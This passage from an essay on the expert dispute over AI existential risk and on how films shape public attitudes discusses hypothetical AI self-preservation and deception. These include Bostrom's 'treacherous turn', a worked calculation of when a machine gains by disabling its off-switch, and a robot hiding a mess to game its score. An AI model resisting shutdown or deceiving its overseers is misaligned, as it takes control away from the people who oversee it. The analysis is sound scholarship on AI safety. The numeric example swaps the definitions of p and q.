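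McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control, disagreed with its reassurance. When someone later wrote to ask what had become of the promised rationale, he replied that many people had supported the reassuring wording. But he thought an "AI chain reaction", his term for machines that repeatedly improve themselves, "should not be dismissed" as a possibility for the next few decades. He also told the correspondent that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. On another occasion he called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

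## The dispute among experts, 2010 to 2021

AI improved quickly after the AAAI panel met. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used a neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies then began to spend heavily on deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large collections of examples. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that combined such networks with search, beat one of the world's best Go players. These systems were still narrow, but the field no longer looked stuck, and the argument about its dangers moved from mailing lists and specialist meetings into newspapers.

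In spring 2014, cinemas were showing *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind survives his death in a computer. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film to introduce a warning in The Independent, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" was tempting but could be the worst mistake in history.

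They argued that such machines are possible because no physical law stops people from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design, as Good had said in 1965, though perhaps not in the way the film showed. They wrote that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would answer "call us when you get here". Yet the four found little serious research on AI's risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

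Comparing AI to aliens that have already set out assumes that human-level AI is on its way, which sceptics dispute. The four also did not explain why a machine would act against people's wishes. Tying the warning to a film may have attracted readers, but the headline presented it as Hawking's comment on the film, even though Russell was the only AI researcher of the four.

### Goals instead of malice

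In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that it could be dangerous without any ill will.

He began from what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Making the car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

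Bostrom then argued that very different goals call for many of the same means. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, and gains more materials and computing power. His best-known example is a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, because its goal sets no limit. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compares this to how people treat weaker species. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and road builders destroy anthills without hating ants.

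Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), he tried to correct two misunderstandings of this argument. One was that it assumed human-level AI was coming soon. He and Bostrom expected it later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe would take decades of work. The other was that machines would "wake up" and turn on humanity. Muehlhauser thought that human extinction would be a side effect of a machine using every available resource to reach its goal. He admitted that this did not prove the danger was serious, since the technical problems might look easier after more research, or governments might cooperate as they had to protect the ozone layer.

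Bostrom also argued that a weak machine's good behaviour in the laboratory is little evidence that it will be safe when it is stronger. A machine that has a goal, and understands that people will correct it if it misbehaves, has reason to cooperate until it is too strong to stop. He called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". This makes the theory hard to test, because a safe machine and one that is waiting would look the same. Bostrom used stories too, opening his book with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them and put off the question of how to tame it.

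### Ng and Brooks on how far off the danger was

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark, from an interview available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, became the sceptics' best-known line.

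Ng based this view on evidence from machine translation. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed nearly all the matching texts in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. Ng concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on a problem so far off.

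Russell replied that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because companies were spending huge sums on making AI more capable, while nobody was moving billions of people to Mars. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

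Russell's reply addresses how distant the danger is, but not Ng's point about productive work. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and mass, while nobody in 2015 knew how a superhuman machine would work. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, partly answered Ng's point by describing faults that researchers could study in existing learning systems. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its goal does not mention vases, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its score depends on the mess it can see. Solutions to these problems might not carry over to far more capable machines, but by then it was hard to argue that researchers had nothing useful to do.

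Rodney Brooks, who had spent decades building robots, put the danger just as far away in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), calling it a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He wrote that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years. A deep-learning program could pick out pictures of cats without understanding what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. A Roomba reacted to a person as it did to a chair. Brooks did not think faster computers alone would change this. He gave the example of winged aircraft, which people had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

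Brooks's argument was weaker when he gave dates. He cited a review of 95 forecasts of human-level AI by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. He concluded that nobody knows when such AI will come, but in that case he could not be confident that it would take centuries.

Brooks's later argument about "Hollywood scenarios" does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Films usually put one astonishing machine into a world otherwise much like the present. In *Blade Runner*, people can build an android that passes for a woman, but the hero calls her from a payphone. Brooks argued that many earlier inventions would already have changed the world by the time advanced AI arrived, and Inverse summarised that world as almost unrecognisable. People would have lived with many less capable and less troublesome machines first, and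 learned from them. By this argument, Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence also applies to the people warning about AI, who may have imagined a single new machine in an otherwise unchanged world.

Not everyone who gave a warning made that mistake. In 2019, Russell told Fortson, a journalist at *The Times*, that he expected machines to improve through a steady series of advances, and that people would not wake up one morning to find HAL in charge. He thought that superintelligence still needed several breakthroughs and might take 70 or 80 years, but that work on making it safe should start immediately. Gradual progress would give people more chances to correct mistakes. They would lose that advantage if they came to depend on the machines faster than they learned to control them, as in the passage by Kaczynski that had troubled Joy.

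Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion because the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially, an obstacle Lighthill had stressed in 1973. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes him as saying that the barriers to truly creative machines may be fundamental. He did not rule out a machine that repeatedly improved itself, and thought that "a few people" should study whether it was possible.

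### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, another AAAI panellist, headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In 2016 he tried to show that few experts were alarmed about superintelligence. That March, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

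None of the 80 respondents chose the next ten years. Six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which covered 92.5% of the replies. *MIT Technology Review* published his article that September under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

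In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only when they expected superintelligent AI, not whether they were worried about it. Russell was one of the fellows Etzioni surveyed and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had used the reply of a prominent advocate of AI safety research as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same figures would support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near, and added that ignoring every catastrophe more than 25 years away would also mean ignoring much of climate change.

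Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had asked about consequences in an earlier survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The World Economic Forum article reports that respondents to the same survey gave an average probability of 40% to "on balance good" and 8% to an existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people. Neither poll can show what most AI researchers thought, but Etzioni's shows that hardly any of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years.

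Dafoe and Russell also questioned how far experts can foresee a breakthrough. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but experts have also correctly doubted many promised technologies, including several in AI's history.

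Etzioni's article had quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. In his response, Etzioni apologised for the quotation and said he and his critics agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not explain why timing should settle the question of danger.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Etzioni had a better argument about the machines themselves. He wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). A chess program, for example, solves hard problems without choosing its own aims. This is a good reason to expect some very capable systems to be safe. But those warning about AI were thinking of machines that make and carry out their own plans, and companies have commercial reasons to build those too.

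Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people associate intelligence with domination because of their own evolution. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. In their view, however, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and the goals come from instincts that natural selection produced. AI systems have not evolved in that way, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. Zador and LeCun suggested that people descended from elephants might not link intelligence with dominance, because female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

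This is a strong argument against a machine that spontaneously wants power, and Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2001. It does not apply to Bostrom's argument, in which the machine seeks to survive because that helps it do what its makers asked. Russell wrote that a machine will avoid "death" whether or not engineers build in a wish for self-preservation, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

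A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a machine scores 1 if it completes its task and 0 if it does not. If it keeps running, it will succeed with probability *q*, but there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch costs it an amount *c* on the same scale. Its expected scores are

leave the switch alone: *q*(1 − *p*)

disable the switch: *q* − *c*

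Disabling the switch gives the higher score whenever *c* is less than *pq*. If the machine has a 90% chance of success (*p*) and a 10% chance of someone switching it off (*q*), disabling the switch raises its score at any cost below 0.09. The calculation does not depend on the task, so the result is the same for fetching coffee as for running a power station.

To resist being switched off, a machine must know that the switch exists, understand what it does, and be able to interfere with it. Its goal must also not penalise interference. No system in 2019 met these conditions outside artificial test settings, so Russell's argument did not imply that existing software would resist its operators. He was writing about superintelligent machines, which he expected to think of the switch before people used it.

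LeCun answered Russell in a public discussion on Facebook after the article appeared. He thought engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add further terms to the goal when they noticed bad behaviour. The two were now arguing about engineering instead of instinct. LeCun expected people to notice faults while they could still correct them. Russell worried that a sufficiently capable machine with a faulty goal would have a reason to prevent the correction.

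Russell also proposed a way to avoid the problem. In "The Off-Switch Game", he and three colleagues at Berkeley studied a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose it is considering an action equally likely to be worth +20 or −10 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of 5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the action only if it is good, so the expected value is half of 20, or 10. The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner in control of the switch. The result depends on the owner judging well and on the machine remaining uncertain, since a machine that is sure of its goal gains nothing by waiting.

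Brooks thought the danger was incoherent for another reason. He said that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal set by people would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell agreed that it probably would, but said it would have no reason to care, because the problems concerned things that people had left out of its goal. In Brooks's example, a Roomba treats a person as one more obstacle. This is harmless because the Roomba is weak, but a stronger machine that treated people the same way would be the kind Bostrom described.

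Steven Pinker argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will remove the serious risks before they do damage. Russell replied that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what might go wrong, so it cannot be a reason to tell them to stop. He also said the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had severely curtailed the nuclear industry, and concluded that ignoring AI's risks could deprive people of its benefits too.

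### Replies to the argument and replies to the films

Eden complained that critics of these warnings often attacked the plots of films, and that some even attributed those plots to authors who had taken care to reject them. The complaint is fair to some of the sceptics' arguments, but Ng's evidence from translation, Selman's point about exponential growth and Brooks's account of what robots could not do did not depend on films about AI. The sceptics were more likely to describe a villain when they discussed the goals a powerful machine would have.

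Brooks's 2014 article is the clearest example. He named *2001*, *Colossus* and *I, Robot*, said that in each a computer decided it knew better than people and began murdering them, and called worry about "intentionally evil" AI pure fear-mongering. He also described MIRI's researchers as worried about evil AI, although Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2001 that malice was not the problem. Zador and LeCun likewise opened with HAL and Skynet, and did not mention Bostrom or Russell. They cited Asimov's First Law to support their view that a machine will serve whatever goals people set for it, although Asimov's stories are about the Laws going wrong. They accepted that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but said the robots would "remain under our command".

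Some people who warned about AI had encouraged this reading. Elon Musk, who had no background in AI research, described developing AI as "summoning the demon", which suggests malice more strongly than anything in *Colossus*. A reply that mentions a film may still contain a good argument. Zador and LeCun's account of evolution counters the idea that intelligence brings a desire for power, wherever that idea came from.

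Russell called the sceptics' replies "forms of denial" and began with the weakest. Some people had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, or that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The 2016 Stanford report especially surprised him with its claim that, "unlike in the movies", superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell noted that the report gave no argument for this. He suspected that tribalism led researchers to defend AI against what they saw as an attack.

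Russell was less fair when he concluded that the sceptics had failed to show why superintelligent AI would "necessarily" remain under control. People accept many technologies without proof that they can never fail. A sceptic who thinks a danger is unlikely has to give reasons for a low probability, which Ng, Brooks and LeCun did. Russell could reply that even a small probability matters when the possible loss is so great, but then the argument depends on how small it is, and nobody had a good way to measure that.

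### The quarrel over Terminator pictures

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter was mild, but CNET and BBC News covered it under headlines about protecting humanity from machines, Popular Science reported. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage focused almost entirely on superintelligence. Selman said that the signatories had been trying to show the press that a machine takeover was "not that big of a worry for us".

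Russell responded to such coverage by refusing interviews unless the journalist agreed not to use a picture of the Terminator. Fortson found this slightly ironic, because in 2017 Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. But in that film Russell was warning about weapons that engineers could already build and that people would deliberately aim at other people. The Terminator is a poor illustration of his other concern, a machine that does harm while pursuing a goal its owners chose. The rule did not work very well; a newspaper had recently printed a picture of the Terminator beside a review of his book.

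Yudkowsky said in a 2018 interview that people on all sides were annoyed by the pictures. Their reasons differed. The AI researchers whose views Futurism reported in 2019 feared that the films would make people irrationally afraid of AI, as *Jaws* had made them afraid of the sea. Others feared that the films would make people take the danger too lightly. Sacks, in *How close is the 'Dark Fate' predicted for humanity*, quotes R. P. Eddy, a former member of the White House National Security Council staff, as saying that the Terminator films had made killer AI seem "outlandish". Eddy thought this a disservice, because risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence, and even a small chance of losing all life on Earth is worth discussing.

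Both effects are possible, since a viewer might find hostile machines frightening in a film and still think less of a scientist who warned about them. But Eddy and the researchers were describing how they thought other people reacted, and none of them had evidence from audiences. Campaigners did not agree on tactics either. Sacks reports that Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots often put a still from *The Terminator* in her presentations. She wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, so a picture of an armed machine was closer to her subject than to Bostrom's.

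skluug, the pseudonymous contributor who thinks that advocates should accept the comparison, reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims. People may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. When people ask whether the danger is like *The Terminator*, skluug argues, they are asking about machines exterminating humanity and not about time travel. An expert who says no and then describes machines exterminating humanity will confuse them or look evasive.

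skluug accepts that the films have faults as an illustration. Skynet never does anything especially clever, and its war with people is close to a fair fight, because otherwise there would be no story. If that is what makes the comparison wrong, however, the honest answer is that the danger would be worse than *The Terminator*. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, had written that an AI disaster would not look like the film, but according to skluug he misdescribed it as a story about people building Skynet to slaughter people.

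This is persuasive about Skynet's motive but less so about the pictures. A photograph of a metal skeleton with a gun does not show that Skynet's operators tried to switch it off. Readers who remember that part of *Terminator 2* might understand Russell's argument more quickly, but those who remember only the skeleton will expect a different danger. An honest comparison would need a sentence of explanation, which picture editors usually do not supply.

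### Fears of the future and harms in the present

Several sceptics went further and said that film-like fears drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing or soon would. Zador and LeCun wrote that worry about the Terminator "distracts us from the very real risks of AI", meaning weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports Ng's view that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash the more serious problem of job losses. Futurism reported that Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, said in 2019 that AI was already helping to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. But she thought it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons, which the Terminator films may help to do.

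The researcher Kate Crawford observed in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the people worrying most loudly about superintelligence were wealthy white men. A machine predator might well be the biggest threat to them, she wrote, but biased systems were already harming people with less power. Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published strong evidence of such bias. They tested three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

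These harms were real, and people could measure and correct them, which was a good reason to work on them. That does not show that superintelligence was taking attention from them. Only surveys or experiments could show whether people would have cared more about biased software if they had heard less about killer robots. It is also doubtful that safety research took much money from work on these harms, because it received so little. Musk promised $10 million for safety research in 2015, when technology companies were already spending far more on making AI more capable.

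The critics also disagreed about which danger was real. Zador and LeCun cited an estimate that AI might displace 47% of American jobs. Brooks, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, listed large-scale job destruction with the Singularity among things that people feared but that were not going to happen. Russell thought that the present and future problems had the same cause. He argued that social-media companies had set their programs to maximise clicks, and the programs had learned to manipulate people's preferences. Researchers disagree about how much political harm this has done, but people worried about democracy and people worried about superintelligence could work together on this problem.

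### The European Parliament and the House of Lords

By 2017 legislators were also referring to stories about machines. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots. The first reason it gives mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of a long-standing human fantasy of building intelligent machines. According to Parliament's summary, members adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

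The lawyers' society SCL commented in *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) that it was hard to tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators. Most of the resolution dealt with practical matters, such as who should pay when a driverless car or a medical robot injures someone. The legislators wrote that Asimov's Laws applied to the people who design and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into computer code. An annex advised designers to include a "kill switch" but did not consider that a machine might resist its use. The most criticized proposal was to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" legally responsible for damage.

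Members had removed an explicit warning about loss of control. A draft of May 2016 said that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that unprepared people might then be unable to control it or ensure the survival of the species. The final version kept the reference to Frankenstein but reduced the warning to a statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

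In April 2018 the AI committee of Britain's House of Lords, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee thought popular portrayals of AI were very far from the more mundane reality. AI researchers had told it that Hollywood and sensational reporting had made the public too negative about AI, and some feared that talk of superintelligence was drawing attention from more immediate problems. The claim about the public was the witnesses' opinion, and most of them had an interest in AI being popular.

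The committee advised ministers to build public trust in AI and explain its risks rather than promote an entirely positive picture of it. It also proposed five principles for an ethical code, the last being that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

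## What polls and experiments show about films and public attitudes

Some researchers told the House of Lords that Hollywood had made people too negative about AI. They offered no evidence, but others have tested the claim with newspaper archives, experiments and polls.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest record. Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz collected the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* had published since January 1986 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and mark which hopes and fears about AI it expressed, with three workers reading each paragraph. The workers chose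 from a list that drew on the work of the AAAI panel on AI's long-term future, which Horvitz had set up.

Over the thirty years to 2016, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. AI's share of the newspaper's coverage shrank after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. Towards the end of the period, the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

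This timing doesn't fit the claim about films well. The link between AI articles and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, around when *Terminator 2* came out, but the fear of losing control became common much later. By then deep learning had begun to work, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were giving public warnings. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the rise with the newspaper's 2009 article about the AAAI panel, so they were partly measuring journalists' reports of experts' worries. Films can't be ruled out, because mentions of AI in fiction also became more common over the thirty years, and *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina* came out just as the warnings multiplied.

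The figures for loss of control also rest on few mentions. The workers marked only 231 in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because some fears were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a more common fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it selected did not express that fear. Requiring two readers to mark a paragraph removed these errors but missed about four in ten of the genuine cases. Their definition of losing control also uses Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples, so a paragraph that merely mentioned one of the films might have counted as a fear.

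Newspaper text is an imperfect measure of public opinion because it shows what journalists and editors thought worth printing, and a reader may find a cheerful article about robots alarming. Fast and Horvitz partly addressed this by training a program to recognise the fear of losing control and running it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion website Reddit. The trend resembled the one in the newspaper, but Reddit's users were not typical of the public, and many of them were probably discussing the same news stories.

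### The "killer robots" experiments

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposed weapons that choose their own targets, of using its name to scare people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The answers were almost the same. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

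Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young also tested the influence of films and described the results in Good Authority, a website on political research. They asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference to the views of the sample as a whole. When asked to explain their views in their own words, only a few people mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or military reasons for having humans make the decision to kill.

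With 500 people in each half, a difference smaller than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also tested only a brief reminder of films. If most Americans already think of the Terminator when they hear about armed robots, a list of films adds nothing, and the two halves would give the same answers even if films had shaped the opinions of both.

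Carpenter (2013), in *beyond robopocalypticism*, suggested that the influence might run the other way. Hollywood also portrays loyal and heroic robots, yet public debate keeps returning to robot uprisings. She suspected that people focus on that story because they are already uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva (2016) that support for autonomous weapons rose in his own research when he presented them as more necessary. A military argument could therefore change people's answers, although the name "killer robots" had not.

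Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of the films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and that those who had answered the film questions first opposed them even more strongly. They concluded that killer-robot fiction affects this small group of science fiction fans but not the general population.

The difference between fans and other people is weak evidence for that conclusion, because nobody assigned the fans to watch the films. Someone who has seen every robot film may already have been interested in what machines might do, and the same interest may have led her to read about military drones. Fans may also differ in age, sex or politics. The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence, because the order of the questions did not depend on their tastes. But fans were a small part of the sample, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually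 find an effect in one of them by chance. A reminder can also bring to mind an opinion that people already held.

### Viewers' attitudes to AI

Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI in general. Again, the viewing may not cause the support, since people who like technology may also enjoy stories about it. If the films do frighten these viewers, the effect is too small to outweigh their liking for technology.

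The two results are compatible, because a person can welcome AI and still oppose arming it. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Delaware report from around 2020, similarly found that more than half of Americans worried that AI might eventually threaten humanity's existence, yet only a small percentage believed it would do more harm than good. Lee had found in 1963 that Americans could both admire computers and be uneasy about them.

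In a 2022 study, Karim Nader and colleagues at the University of Texas asked Americans how realistic they found the AI in films and television. Those who found it realistic were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or carries out surveillance. This fits the critics' view that films misdirect people's fears, but the study doesn't show which belief came first, because someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will also find films about one realistic.

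An experiment can test a film's effect by assigning who watches what. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. People who felt this way tended to see such robots as more relevant to them, and those who saw them as more relevant tended to be more open to them. Only the first finding compares the two groups, while the other two are correlations. A film can also misinform people about robots while making them feel they understand robots better.

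One film about one robot also can't represent the whole genre, and audiences might respond quite differently to *The Terminator*. But even a frightening film can make a technology attractive. The film scholar David Kirby credits *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, with raising enthusiasm for the technology.

### Where people say their ideas come from

Comparing viewers of AI films with non-viewers is difficult because there are few non-viewers. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19% of Americans had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), by Kelley, Yang and colleagues, who worked mostly at Google, cites that poll and reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted with the polling company Ipsos in July 2019. In the survey, 40% said they had learned about AI from films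 or television shows. Social media (45%) and television reports (42%) were slightly more common sources, but only 13% mentioned using products that contained AI.

These figures show that films were a common source of ideas about AI when few people knowingly used it, but not what people learned from the films. One American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, where AI "ALWAYS ends badly". Others may have learned from the same films that AI was made up for entertainment.

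Few British people mentioned films when Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked them how they would describe AI to a friend, in a survey reported in *Scary Robots* (2019). The survey had 1,078 respondents, weighted to represent the United Kingdom, and 622 of them answered this question. A quarter of those 622 talked about robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named Spielberg's *A.I.*, whose full title includes the words "artificial intelligence", and two named *The Terminator*. The question did not cover where people's ideas came from, so some who talked about robots may have got the idea from a film without naming it.

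Cave and colleagues then presented eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Respondents said whether they had heard of each idea, then rated how much it concerned them and how likely they thought it was, both on ten-point scales. The table gives five of the ideas. "Concerned" and "likely" count only people who chose one of the three points nearest that end of the scale.

| Idea about AI | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
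|---|---|---|---|
| Makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Makes people over-reliant on machines and replaces them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Caters to people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Provides smarter weapons for the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Enables computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |

Forty-five percent of respondents worried that computers might become more powerful than people, the idea closest to the Terminator films. The description did not mention rebellion or killing, so some of the 45% may have had something much milder in mind than Skynet. A slightly larger share worried about dependence on machines or about losing human company. Smarter weapons for respondents' own side were supposed to be a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about them as were excited by them.

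*Scary Robots* also reports that 39% of people with less education and lower incomes knew the idea of machine power, compared with 47% of better-off people. This is a small puzzle for anyone who blames the press, because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator, and Cave and colleagues had expected the first group to know the idea especially well. Men knew it better than women did, possibly because film-makers and publishers have long aimed science fiction at boys.

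Respondents were also uneasy for a reason that did not depend on stories. About 62% felt unable to influence how AI developed. Asked why, they said that companies would go ahead regardless, that politicians never listened, or that nobody would think of asking them. The Royal Society similarly reports that people in its public discussions judged machine learning largely by how much control they would have over it. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the Society's workshops, found that control was also a recurring theme of films about AI. Films may have taught people to ask who is in control, but people who distrust large companies and governments would probably ask that anyway.

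### What people can imagine and what they expect

A person can describe a robot uprising in detail without believing that one will happen. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and 30 with different students in 2024 and 2025.

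The students found the bad future easier to describe than the good one. About a third just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better hospitals or a robot that did the dishes, and they could think of very few films that showed one. One possible reason for this shortage, suggested earlier at the Royal Society's workshops, is that a story needs conflict and a perfect world has none.

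Few of the students expected the films to come true. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed it exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few thought better of AI because they found the films' treatment of it so unfair.

Films still influenced how the students talked. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. One student said that even he was influenced by *The Terminator*, which he had never seen. If he is typical, comparing viewers of the film with non-viewers will miss much of its influence, because both groups know the story from jokes, pictures and conversation.

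Vicsek and Pinter interviewed a small group of educated young people in one city, and they do not claim that the proportions would hold elsewhere. But the difference between imagining something and expecting it may explain why other researchers found references to films throughout people's talk but only weak signs that films influenced their opinions. It also suggests how films might discredit a warning, since someone who doesn't expect loss of control until the 22nd century has little reason to listen to a scientist who raises it now. Vicsek and Pinter mention this possibility but did not test it in their interviews.

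Students in the later interviews relied less on films, because many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some said that using these systems had shown them how exaggerated the films were, while others found the films more believable because a machine could already write fluently.

### Japan and other countries

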